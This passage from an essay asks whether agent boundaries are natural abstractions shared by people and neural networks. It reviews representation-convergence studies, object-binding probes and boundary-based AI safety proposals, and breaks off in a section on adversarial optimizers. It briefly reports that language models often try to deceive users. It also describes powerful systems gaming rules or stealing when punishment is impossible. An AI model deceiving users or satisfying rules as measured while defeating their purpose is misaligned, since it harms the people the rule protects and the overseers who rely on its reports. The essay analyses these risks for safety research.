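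- **Adaptation.** A working thermostat changes its output when the room cools, which looks adaptive. But it follows one fixed rule throughout, so an observer who counts only changes of rule would say that it never adapts.

Abel and colleagues rely partly on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) for their account of boundaries. Many programs that learn to play video games shrink the screen image before using it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the player or part of the game. Jiang shows that this choice changes the optimal value function, which gives the total reward the best possible play would earn from each situation.

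In a simplified version of Jiang's example, a game shows one of two equally likely screens and allows only one move, which scores 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B. Shrinking the screens makes them look identical. If the shrinking counts as part of the player, the game has two situations, worth 1 and 0. If it counts as part of the game, there is one situation, worth 0.5. For a program that always predicts 0.5, a standard theorem guarantees an average score of at least −0.5 under the first description and at least 0.5 under the second. The program behaves identically and averages 0.5 under both.

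The choice can also have practical effects. Suppose a game ends on screen A or B, which require different final moves, and careful play makes A more likely. A learner that can't tell the screens apart should play carefully and then make the move for A. An expert that can tell them apart will win either way, so it has no reason to play carefully. A learner that copies the expert will therefore learn nothing useful.

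### Several frames, but not an arbitrary choice

Abel and colleagues call the decisions that make up a frame arbitrary, but the fact that several frames are possible doesn't show that they are. A train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the track, but the passenger either walks into a door or doesn't, whichever we choose. Similarly, Jiang's two descriptions give different values to the same game but match on every move the program makes and every point it scores. Jiang then develops an analysis that gives the same guarantees wherever one draws the boundary.

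Some frames are also better than others. If we describe a working thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 °C, we can predict that the heating will come on when someone opens a window. Describing a rock as wanting to reach the bottom of a hill lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from gravity. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, though they leave open which principle is right. So calling the choice of frame arbitrary is defensible only in the weak sense that nothing inside the thermostat dictates it. Preferring useful frames is another commitment, but any observer that has to predict its surroundings already has it.

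In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), the definition of an agent similarly depends on what one measures, over how long, and how the system maintains itself. The paper argues that agency is still not an arbitrary effect of the observer, because one can compare systems under the same choices. That makes the answers objective once the choices are fixed, but it doesn't show that different observers would make the same choices.

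*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the worry that if a system needs an outside agent to define its boundary, that agent needs another to define its own, and so on without end. The regress would stop if some systems determined their own boundaries, as a cell that builds and repairs its membrane plausibly does. It would also stop if an observer didn't have to count as an agent. For example, a camera's software can outline a face without anyone first drawing a boundary around the software.

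### Jumping and sliding

Critics of natural abstractions similarly argue that which abstractions are useful depends on the observer. For example, someone who cares only about the position of one molecule in a gas seems to have no use for pressure. Wentworth answers that collisions scramble the molecule's position too, so even this observer, when predicting far enough ahead, can do no better than to know the pressure, temperature and volume. But he accepts that the best summary depends on which quantities an observer can measure.

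Wentworth replied to *Abstractions are not Natural* that natural abstractions form a discrete set, and that a limited agent's goals and senses determine which of them it uses. A reader asked whether this meant that some abstractions take much less computation to use than others, with sharp differences instead of a smooth gradient. Wentworth preferred to say that an observer has three options. It can reason about every low-level detail, which is accurate but takes an enormous amount of computation. It can use a summary that takes little computation but doesn't match the world. Or it can use natural abstractions, which are accurate and take little computation.

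In the essay's grid game, two agents with different goals would divide the same 36 squares differently. This is weaker evidence against observers converging on the same boundaries than it first appears. The squares start in a random pattern, and nothing makes any of them change together, so the agents' goals are the only reason to group them. A street, by contrast, contains people and cups that hold together whatever anyone wants. One commenter adds that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's grouping to predict what the other would do.

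We could test whether boundaries are discrete by gradually changing an observer's purpose and seeing whether the best boundary changes abruptly or gradually. Suppose an observer wants to predict both a walker's injuries and whether the walker will notice a kerb, and we give three possible boundaries invented scores for usefulness.

| Boundary | Predicting injuries | Predicting whether the walker notices the kerb |
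|---|---|---|
| Skin | 4 | 1 |
| Skin and half the stick | 3 | 1 |
| Skin and the whole stick | 3 | 5 |

If noticing the kerb gets less than 20 percent of the weight, the best boundary is the skin. If it gets more, the best boundary also includes the whole stick. Including only half the stick is never best, so the boundary jumps even when the purpose changes gradually.

Maps of the land that a river floods once in ten, twenty and fifty years cover progressively larger areas. Where the banks slope gently, the best boundary shifts gradually with the flood risk the mapmaker cares about, so the claim that boundaries are discrete seems wrong for some rivers, even though it seems right for walkers.

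Alex Altair suggested another defense of the hypothesis: perhaps small changes in goals produce only small changes in abstractions, and a large change in abstractions requires an enormous difference in goals. The stick is a counterexample if this is supposed to hold in every case, because a tiny change in weight near 20 percent adds a whole stick to the walker. It could still be true of most goals, which are not so close to a threshold.

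This leaves a weaker thesis than the original hypothesis. At a given scale and for a given use, there are often only a few good boundaries, and observers who can measure the relevant properties will usually choose the same one. For honeybees, the good boundaries include those around the cell, the bee and the colony, but not one around half a bee and the air beside it. For someone studying how colonies survive the winter, they also include the boundary around the muscles that heat the cluster.

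## Do artificial networks find the same boundaries as people?

Artificial neural networks have no bodies, no parents and no need to catch prey, so if they divide scenes as people do, primate biology can't be the direct reason. Human influence could still explain the match, because most networks learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. Many pretrained networks contain a lot of information about objects, but they agree with one another less closely than early results suggested, and tiny changes to a picture can make them disagree with people.

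### Comparing two networks

A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its representation of the picture. Researchers compare two networks by checking which pictures each one represents similarly. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the tenth number in one needn't correspond to the tenth number in the other.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) measures how similarly two networks represent the same pictures by counting shared neighbours. For each picture, the method finds the ten others with the most similar representations in one network, then the ten most similar in the other. If the two lists share three pictures, the score for that picture is 0.3. The overall score is the average across all the pictures. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. The method can also compare a vision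 network with a language model, if the first gets the pictures and the second gets their captions.

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and in different ways are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave. The hypothesis resembles Wentworth's claim about convergence, but it concerns whole representations rather than individual abstractions.

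Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. And the better a language model was at predicting text, the more the nearest neighbours in its representations tended to match those in vision networks, even though it had learned only from text.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one description. Certain networks learn by predicting which observations occur together, and for these the similarity between observations *a* and *b* ends up as

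log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))],

plus a constant. If cups and saucers each appear in 10 percent of scenes, and appear together in 5 percent, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. That ratio is the same whether one counts pictures or words, so both networks should learn the same similarities. The argument is exact only if images and descriptions lose nothing, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real ones do.

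The highest score between a vision network and a language model was only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Do the scores show convergence?

Larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, larger networks usually describe each picture with more numbers, which inflates some measures when there are only about a thousand pictures. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the best match will tend to be higher for the larger pair even if all the matches are accidental.

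To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the best match each time. They counted only the part of the real score above what shuffling would usually produce. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which pictures are neighbours, but not on how far apart the pictures are.

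*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a car's ten nearest neighbours may just be the only other vehicles. In a much larger set, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the size of the set can't fully explain the fall. The score for pictures and text stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the set, to about 150,000 out of 15 million.

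They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ranked by reasoning and general knowledge. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words.

One of their results complicates the conclusion that vision and language models share broad categories and differ over details. The researchers ranked pairs of pictures by their similarity according to each model, then correlated the rankings. Vision and language models reached 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two vision networks over the whole set, and 77 to 85 percent within single categories. They agreed about as well within categories as they did on how the categories themselves are arranged, so the disagreement isn't simply about fine detail.

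The dispute continued into the autumn of 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that agreement does extend beyond near neighbours and generally grows with model size. A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replied that the measure behind this result, which links all the pictures into a single tree, mostly repeats the neighbour measure. About 88 percent of the links that two models share join a picture to its nearest neighbour. The models share more of the other links than chance would predict, but this overlap doesn't clearly increase with model size.

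Even with a perfect score, we wouldn't know what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If something in a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it could represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "horse or cow on a dark night". We can't determine which by measuring what it responds to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across images and text but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that Huh and colleagues' underlying reality is a series of events, which isn't a representation that other representations could come to match.

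The evidence supports a coarse similarity between models that learned from pictures and models that learned from text. But the text was written by people who live among the things in the pictures, so the two sources are not fully independent. The scores also compare whole pictures, so two networks could both rate two street scenes as alike without dividing either scene into people and lamp posts.

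### Which patches belong together?

Evidence about boundaries has to come from how a network represents the parts of a picture. Vision transformers, a common kind of vision network, divide each picture into a grid of small square patches and build a representation of each patch. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these representations contain enough information to tell if two patches belong to the same object.

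The researchers left the networks unchanged and trained a small extra program called a probe on pictures in which people had outlined the objects. The probe takes the representations *x* and *y* of two patches and calculates a score, *x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*. Training adjusts only the matrix of weights *W* and the number *b*. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. The table shows how much better the trained probes did.

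| How the network learned | Correct answers | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching altered views of the same picture (DINOv2-Large) | 90.2% | 64% |
| Naming the main object in a picture | 84.2% | 42% |
| Matching pictures with captions (CLIP) | 82.9% | 38% |
| Filling in missing patches (MAE) | 76.3% | 14% |

DINOv2 did best, although its original training used no outlines or labels. MAE's result is some evidence against the idea that learning to predict leads to object boundaries, because MAE learns by predicting missing patches. Perhaps a network can fill most gaps from the colours and textures nearby, without working out where objects end.

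A probe might succeed just by recognizing kinds of object, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair must belong to different objects. Li and colleagues tested this with a probe that used only the kind of object, and it did worse. They also made a picture containing two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. The middle layers of DINOv2 kept even the identical cars apart, but the later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

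The probe learned from human outlines, so its success shows that the network has the information to recover those outlines, not that it favours them over others. Another probe might learn to find trogs, the combinations of a dog and a tree trunk. Li and colleagues partly addressed this problem. They took the information that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches, and DINOv2 did worse at its own training task, which involves no outlines. DINOv2 apparently uses some of the same information, though shuffling other information might also have worsened its performance.

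Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the overall accuracy hides large differences. When two patches belonged to the same object, the probe correctly grouped them 97.5 percent of the time if the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6 percent of the time if it covered 64 or more. The main reason was distance. The probability of grouping two patches of one object followed

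P(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*,

where *d* is the distance between them. In one collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* was about 0.43. The part of the probability above 0.43 therefore shrank by nearly two-thirds with every 5.5 patches of distance. A probe like this could easily connect a person's hand to their wrist but would often fail to connect the hand to a foot.

The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. A simpler method, which measured how similar the patches' representations were, had a gap of only 5 to 6 points. A network with this weakness would be more likely to merge two people standing together than a person and a lamp post. Merging two people is a more serious error than slightly misplacing an edge when a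 rule is meant to protect individual people.

Partly covered objects caused no extra difficulty once Singal had matched them for size. The probe also grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with a mug, as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole. So the information it detected doesn't mark the handle as a separate thing and isn't enough to outline the handle alone.

### One click, several outlines

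Segment Anything, a model that Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever a user clicks on in a picture. A click on a walker's sleeve could refer to the sleeve, the coat or the walker, so the model returns three outlines, which often correspond to a subpart, a part and a whole. During training, only the outline closest to the correct one counted towards the model's error, so the model wasn't penalized for offering the others.

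This handles granularity sensibly, but it isn't independent evidence that the levels are natural. People drew or corrected the outlines that early versions of the model were trained on, and those versions then helped produce most of the outlines for the final version. By the definition of convergence used here, much of the model's agreement with people is copying. The user also still has to choose between the three outlines.

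Outlines and same-object probes treat a person as just another object, so they provide little evidence about agent boundaries. One test would be to show a network a video of a person feeling for the kerb with a stick and another of the same person walking with the stick under one arm. The stick moves with the body in both. If the network grouped the stick with the person more strongly in the first video, common motion alone wouldn't explain the difference.

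### Networks raised like chicks

Most networks learn from millions of photographs taken by people, but researchers can also train a network only on what a newly hatched chick sees. This removes human choices about what to photograph and tests whether a general learning method would find the same objects as a chick's brain.

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, researchers raised chicks in chambers containing a single object, then built virtual copies of the chambers in a video-game engine. They trained vision transformers on first-person views from an agent moving around inside. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognize the object from new angles. The training used no labels, but it did use the order in which the views appeared.

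*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* found that vision transformers and newborn chicks also fail alike. Both learned to recognize objects from seeing ordinary objects, but not from seeing line drawings. Convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture with small filters, learned from both. A shared failure is useful evidence because a network could match the chicks' successes just by being good at every task. But the convolutional networks had the same training goal as the transformers and similar views, so whether a network resembles a chick depends partly on its design.

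The result is different for separating an object from its background, which is closer to finding a boundary. The chicks described earlier could recognize an object against new backgrounds after seeing it against only one. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* compared real and artificial chicks on this test. The artificial chicks ran various learning algorithms and lived in virtual copies of the real chambers. Every real chick passed, and none of the artificial chicks did. The algorithms had learned the object and its background together.

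The pictures show only one background, so they don't require a learner to store the object and background separately. The real chicks may have done so because they inherited an expectation about objects, as Spelke argues, or because they learned in a way that these algorithms did not. Either explanation counts against the idea that any competent learner would find the object's boundary from those views. A defender of natural abstractions could fairly reply that one object in one chamber is a very poor sample of the world, and that a learner with more varied experience would have more reason to separate objects from backgrounds.

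### The apple and the toaster

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the May 2026 post that compared shared abstractions to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, attributes agreement between networks and people to the similar pressures under which they learn. On this view, the agreement needn't reflect the structure of the world. The post's central example is a classifier, a network that labels what is in a picture. A person and the classifier both label an ordinary photograph of an apple "apple". Someone then uses an optimizer to make tiny changes to the picture that raise the classifier's score for "toaster". A person still sees an apple with some faint noise, but the classifier now assigns a high score to "toaster". Researchers call such pictures adversarial images.

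Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A small colour picture contains about 150,000 brightness values. Suppose changing any one of them by the smallest possible step raises or lowers the "toaster" score by 0.0001. Changing every value by one step in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 0.04, because most of the effects cancel out. An optimizer that picks the right direction for every value can raise the score by 15. Ordinary photographs almost never contain such a combination, so testing a classifier on more of them is unlikely to reveal the problem.

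The post concludes that the classifier learned a somewhat different abstraction from the human one, and that the two happen to coincide on natural images. This conclusion is reasonable for the category "apple" but less clearly so for boundaries, because a classifier can give an apple the wrong name without misplacing its edge. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could also say that it concerns capable, general-purpose learners, whereas a classifier is a narrow system.

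The difference between people and classifiers may depend on the classifier's design. The post describes a method by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan in which a classifier receives copies of each picture at several resolutions and has to give a consistent answer. Changes that fooled this classifier often made sense to people too. The optimizer turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow, and it turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. The post takes this as evidence that human-like visual abstractions are convergent for learners that meet a requirement of this kind about scale, rather than for all learners.

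The method is less robust than it first appeared. In a 2024 evaluation, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed that its randomness and its way of combining answers made it hard for standard attacks to find the most damaging changes. Attacks designed for the method succeeded much more often. The clouds and elephants still suggest that comparing resolutions brings a classifier closer to human vision, but they don't show that the two share an abstraction, because a weak optimizer may find only the changes that people understand and miss others that a stronger one would find.

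Several readers thought the post separated features of the world too sharply from habits of learners. One reply in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that wings evolved repeatedly because physics allows only certain ways of flying, so the convergence and the physical laws are aspects of the same phenomenon. This is right about pressures that every learner faces, but it doesn't apply to pressures from a particular collection of photographs or network design. The results for MAE and convolutional networks suggest that these matter too.

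Another reader expected the amount of convergence to vary with the environment. Systems that learn chess would share many abstractions, while systems that learn a sprawling strategy game would depend more on what they happened to learn first, because they could break the game down in many ways. A third reader suggested training one learner on another's answers and checking whether the two then treat new cases alike. For boundaries, a network could learn from one person's outlines of cups, dogs and people, and then outline a walker with a stick. Agreement with that person about the stick would be more informative than agreement about another cup, because the training outlines would fit several ways of treating the stick.

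## Which boundaries worth protecting could be natural abstractions?

Even if every person and machine drew the same boundary around a pedestrian, a safety rule would need more than that agreement. The boundary would also have to surround something that matters, and crossing it would have to be roughly what we want to prevent. Skin meets this standard fairly well. The boundaries around people's minds and choices matter at least as much, but where they lie depends partly on human norms.

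### What the proposals would protect

The most explicit proposal is davidad's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" ("deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions). In 2022, davidad suggested that people could find a set of features of the world, each equal to zero when nothing is wrong and negative otherwise, such that humanity would very likely survive if they all stayed near zero. People would have to understand these features and be able to keep them near zero using existing science. Lakin's *Safety first* (2024) includes davidad's analogy that you can protect your ears by keeping sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music.

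davidad hoped to build these features from a natural abstraction of boundaries. Respecting boundaries would require less than respecting everything people would value on reflection, but more than not killing everyone. Lakin's *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) quotes his idea of a "night watchman", an AI system powerful enough to stop its citizens from going to war with one another, but which does nothing beyond providing basic security. Its score depends on the citizen who is worst off. One way to write this is

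*U* = min over citizens *i* of min(*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ),

where *b*ᵢ is zero if nobody has violated citizen *i*'s boundaries and *r*ᵢ is zero if the citizen has enough natural resources. If one person is at −10 and everyone else is at zero, the score is −10. If everyone is at −1, it is −1. Such a system couldn't sacrifice one person for the convenience of millions, but it would search every home in a country to prevent a single kidnapping. Lakin disagrees with having an AI system minimize violations in this way.

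In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says his ultimate goal is to formalize rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries aren't enough and that designers would have to specify some other things separately, such as clean water and air. Lakin, who prefers the word "membranes", also aims only at minimal safety. Someone whose membrane is intact stays alive and keeps control of what is inside it, but isn't guaranteed anything good from the outside world.

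Critch treats boundaries as more basic than preferences. To respect a bacterium's boundary, an observer needs to know only how information and influence normally pass between the cell and its surroundings, not what the bacterium prefers or whether it has preferences at all.

### What counts as a crossing

A rule against crossing boundaries needs a definition of a crossing. davidad gave one in a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. It compares two models of a person. In the boundary model, the outside world affects the person only through the usual channels, such as the senses. The fuller model uses the same variables but allows any influence from outside. An action crosses the boundary if it makes the boundary model's predictions less accurate relative to the fuller model's.

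Suppose someone slips a tasteless drug into a woman's tea. The boundary model, which includes only what she perceives, gives a 0.01 probability that she will fall asleep in the next ten minutes. The fuller model, which includes the drug, gives 0.9. If she falls asleep, the surprisal is higher under the boundary model by log₂(0.9/0.01), or about 6.5 bits. If someone instead asks her to close the window, both models predict her response equally well, so the request doesn't cross her boundary.

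The definition doesn't mention preferences, but it gives some uncomfortable answers. davidad applied it to a list of cases that a reader had suggested:

- Ordinary speech probably doesn't cross a boundary, even if it distracts someone.
- Destroying all of a person's food sources almost certainly doesn't.
- Withholding a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't.
- Encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably does, because people can typically walk to nearby streets.
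- Showing someone an advertisement might, if its effect is unlike that of ordinary human interactions.

Davidad wants to specify water and sustenance separately because of the answer about food. He calls advertising a weak point, because existing advertisements are "pretty bad" and the definition allows whatever is typical. The example about concrete has a similar problem. If the person was already effectively a prisoner, he says, more concrete would add no prediction error and so would not count as a further boundary crossing.

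### Eight candidates

Four tests help to judge which boundaries could support a safety rule: whether the boundary improves predictions for an observer who has no interest in human values, whether different observers find it, whether its granularity is fixed, and whether it surrounds something that matters morally. The answers in the table are judgements, not measurements.

| Boundary | Improves predictions | Different observers find it | Granularity fixed | Matters morally |
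|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell membrane | Yes | Yes, if they can observe cells | Mostly | Rarely in itself |
| Skin | Yes | Very probably | Mostly | Usually |
| Mind and its channels | Partly | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Personal autonomy | Partly | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Home and property | Yes, for human behaviour | If they study people | By law | Often |
| Computer network | Yes | If they can observe data traffic | By design | Through its users |
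| Social group | Sometimes | Doubtful | No | Varies |
| National border | Yes, for human behaviour | If they study people | By treaty, with disputes | Varies |

A boundary doesn't merit protection just because it is clear. A rock has a much clearer boundary than a friendship, but usually nobody minds if someone splits the rock. A system that protected every cell membrane would have to stop people from cooking or washing their hands, because both kill bacteria.

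The skin is the best candidate. The parts of a body move together, which makes the body easy to pick out, and someone who breaks another person's skin usually hurts them. But some things that matter, such as a blind person's cane, are outside the skin, and some threats begin inside it. According to *Safety first*, davidad thinks a boundary rule could help to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the person's Markov blanket. Doses are another difficulty. One reader asks whether feeding someone a little alcohol, or breathing carbon dioxide near them, violates their boundary. An observer can use chemistry to measure how much of each enters the body, but not to determine which amounts are too much.

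Observers can also agree about a body's physical boundaries but disagree about whose body counts morally. In *Dialogue* (2026), a debate with Gabriel Alfour, davidad says that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks of pregnancy and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive independently. Neither disputes the biology, but Alfour doubts that this point marks a real moral difference, since most babies would also die without their parents.

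A boundary around the mind is harder to define because information is supposed to cross it. A true weather report and a false one can use the same words and change the listener's beliefs by the same number of bits, so measuring how much information gets in can't distinguish them. davidad mentions a separate criterion for deception, but it requires a model of what people believe, and he thinks no such model can be completely accurate. He also suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, but one reader thought commercial and national competition would rule out such a ban.

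Information also leaves the mind. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* borrows an example from Daniel Dennett about someone selling a used computer. The seller hopes for $500 to $800 and would normally get about $550, but the buyer notices signs of satisfaction in the seller's face and pushes the price lower. Everyone reads faces to some extent, and the flow of information alone doesn't show when this becomes a violation.

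A person's autonomy may even depend on how little the observer knows. Lakin remarks that someone who could scan and simulate your brain would no longer see you as sovereign, so the boundary abstraction would fail. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to restrain a system much more capable than people. davidad suggests using boundaries to identify humans and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the system's model represents them as predictable machinery. That could work, but the decision to treat humans as players would come from the designers, not from the structure of the world.

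A computer network has one of the most exact boundaries in the table because engineers build it that way. Lakin proposes giving encryption keys only to the programs that need access to a resource, so that anyone can check which programs are inside. A company whose staff all work from home has no such boundary. One of Lakin's readers points out that its only physical boundaries are its employees' bodies. Another reader argues that two friends who work well together form a larger being with its own membrane. Lakin replies that many possible membranes exist and people don't value most of them. This is sensible, but choosing which ones to protect then requires some of the information about human values that boundaries were meant to replace.

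### Conventions as real patterns

One can argue that property lines and national borders are candidates, though the fact that people invented them seems to count against them, because conventions are real regularities that any observer of humans would have to learn. Suppose two gardens share an unbroken lawn, with no fence. Knowing only about soil and grass wouldn't explain why each neighbour stops mowing at the same invisible line, but an observer who knows the property line can predict the mowing, where each family puts its chairs, and who complains about a new shed.

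The property line is close to being a natural latent. An observer could infer it from where the neighbours mow, where they put their chairs, or the land registry's records, and someone who already knows the line learns little about the chairs from the mowing. It is also a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because it allows a shorter description of the neighbours' behaviour.

This reply seems right about prediction. The observer does have to study people, as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested for money and promises, but an AI system working among people will need to do that anyway. The reply's weakness is that bad conventions are equally predictable. Under racial segregation, the line between two sections of a bus predicted very accurately where people sat, and an observer could have learned it from the signs, the passengers or the police, but that was no reason to enforce it.

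One of davidad's readers accepts that people have to choose some boundaries and sees an advantage in this, because designers could simply program a system to respect the boundaries the law already protects. They would then rely on legislators to decide which boundaries deserve protection. The natural abstraction hypothesis would explain only why the system could understand the law.

### Does respect for boundaries emerge by itself?

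In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch offers a more ambitious reason to think that norms about boundaries aren't arbitrary. He conjectures that when living systems form colonies, they tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries. Very different systems could describe a boundary using general concepts such as causation and mutual information, so they could agree to respect it more easily than they could agree about a peculiar taste. Respect for boundaries would be a Schelling point, an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to. Critch calls this speculation, though he suspects someone could prove a theorem.

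Critch's human example is the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. He thinks of the scientific establishment as a kind of superhuman intelligence and notes that respect for autonomy is among its most firmly codified principles. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he extends the idea to civilizations that never meet but reason about what the others would accept, and he expects respect for boundaries to be fairly normal among them too. No evidence bears directly on this. Readers can check the Belmont Report, but people wrote it for other people, so it can't show that different kinds of systems would converge on its principles.

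*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* tries to support the conjecture with game theory. In poker, a player who pretends to match a bet without putting in the full amount may win that hand. If the table tolerates this, honest players leave for another table, so tables that enforce the rules attract people who are worth playing with.

Simple numbers show when this works. Suppose two neighbours each gain 3 per season if they respect each other's gardens and 1 if both steal. Someone who steals from a respectful neighbour gains 5 that season, but the neighbour then steals in every later season. Let δ be the probability, after each season, that they will remain neighbours for another. Respect is at least as good as stealing if

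3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. So respect can last if the neighbours expect to meet often enough.

In the same calculation, permanent theft is also stable, since neither neighbour gains by being the only one to stop. Repeated play can support many other norms too, including some in which a weaker party pays tribute, so the argument doesn't show that neighbours will settle on respecting boundaries in particular. It also depends on retaliation. A neighbour too powerful to punish could gain 5 every season by stealing, so stealing would be its better choice at any value of δ. A much more powerful AI system would be in that neighbour's position towards people if it had no other reason to respect them.

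A commenter on Critch's post raises a different objection, that boundaries are useful for coordination but are not ends in themselves. The commenter's examples include a baby, who acquires boundaries gradually, a dying person, who gradually loses agency, and two people locked in a tiny closet, who have to get along without any personal space. On this view, people should choose boundaries to suit their situation and goals. If so, an observer would need to know those goals to find the right boundaries.

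### Are boundaries simpler than values?

In a comment quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad calls defending the boundaries of sentient beings "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as a target based on human values. The example of skin supports this comparison, since it is much easier to describe where a body ends than what makes a life good.

One objection is that people can suffer terrible harm without anything crossing their boundaries. Someone could kill a man's family and leave him untouched. A reader of Lakin's post imagines that a man called Steve has an enemy who creates minds Steve would care about, hurts them, and never tells him. Another describes a billion AI systems that each release a small amount of toxic gas and together make the planet uninhabitable. A commenter on the compilation describes a system that runs the whole economy until people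 have forgotten how to run it, then stops maintaining the machines they depend on. Lakin replies that if the system had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. But promises are a human convention, so this answer complicates the boundary rule.

*A necessary membrane formalism feature*, by the reader who invented Steve's case, extends the objection. It argues that if an AI system can hurt Steve without piercing his membrane, a rule against piercing won't reliably protect him from a system that wants to hurt him. His membrane would also have to cover the process that forms the system's preferences about him. A membrane that extended into the design of someone else's AI would no longer resemble anything an observer could find by watching Steve.

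The opposite problem is that people want many boundary crossings. The discussion under *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* gives the examples of a vaccination, a dinner guest who eats your food, and a tourist who enters a country and later leaves. davidad's example is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A system that protected skin too strictly would block the surgeon even with the patient's consent. He hopes that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", rules for opening boundaries by consent, will solve this, but in 2024 he didn't know how to work out the mathematics.

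Critch's test for the paramecia is whether each one opened up by following its own decision rule. This is a start, but a patient who signs a consent form because the surgeon lied about the risks would also pass. To exclude this case, the definition needs an account of informed consent, which is one of the norms that boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

One of Lakin's critics suspects that every definition of a membrane will be too narrow or too broad. A narrow definition would leave easy ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing their membrane. A definition broad enough to prevent that would make people's membranes overlap, so they would pierce one another's constantly and only implied consent would separate acceptable piercings from harmful ones. The critic doesn't prove this, and davidad's hypothesis requires much less than a complete account of harm. A rule that prevented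 massacres and pandemics would be valuable even if it allowed cruel lies. Still, the examples show that the simple part of the rule covers mainly physical attacks, and that each further protection requires more knowledge of what people care about.

davidad himself has since become more optimistic about the harder target. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes his departure from the Safeguarded AI programme, announced in April 2026, and his turn towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. In *Dialogue*, he argues that the most advanced language models have now grasped a natural abstraction of goodness itself. If he is right, boundaries lose much of their advantage as the simpler thing to learn. Alfour replies that nobody has found such an abstraction, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how one asks.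 davidad accepts that the models often try to deceive their users and don't act reliably on what he thinks they have understood.

Even if he is right about what the models understand, boundary rules would still be easier to check. Overseers can see whether a system has cut someone's skin, but to judge whether it has acted well, they might have to settle arguments like the one about abortion. Most of this advantage would disappear when checking for manipulation or a lack of informed consent, because a manipulated person may look and sound just like a willing one.

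## Would a shared boundary hold an optimizer that works against it?

An AI system can know exactly where a person's boundary lies and still cross it. A burglar and a householder agree about where the door is and which side is the inside, and the burglar uses this knowledge to get in. The hardest case for a boundary rule is an adversarial optimizer, a system that searches for actions that satisfy the rule as it is measured while defeating its purpose. Such a system can do this without being hostile, as long as its goal is easier to reach by crossing the boundary and it is skilled enough at searching.

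### Four conditions

Suppose a delivery robot works on crowded pavements under a rule against pushing people. The rule will protect them only if four conditions hold:

1. Representation: the robot's model of the world includes people and roughly where each one ends.
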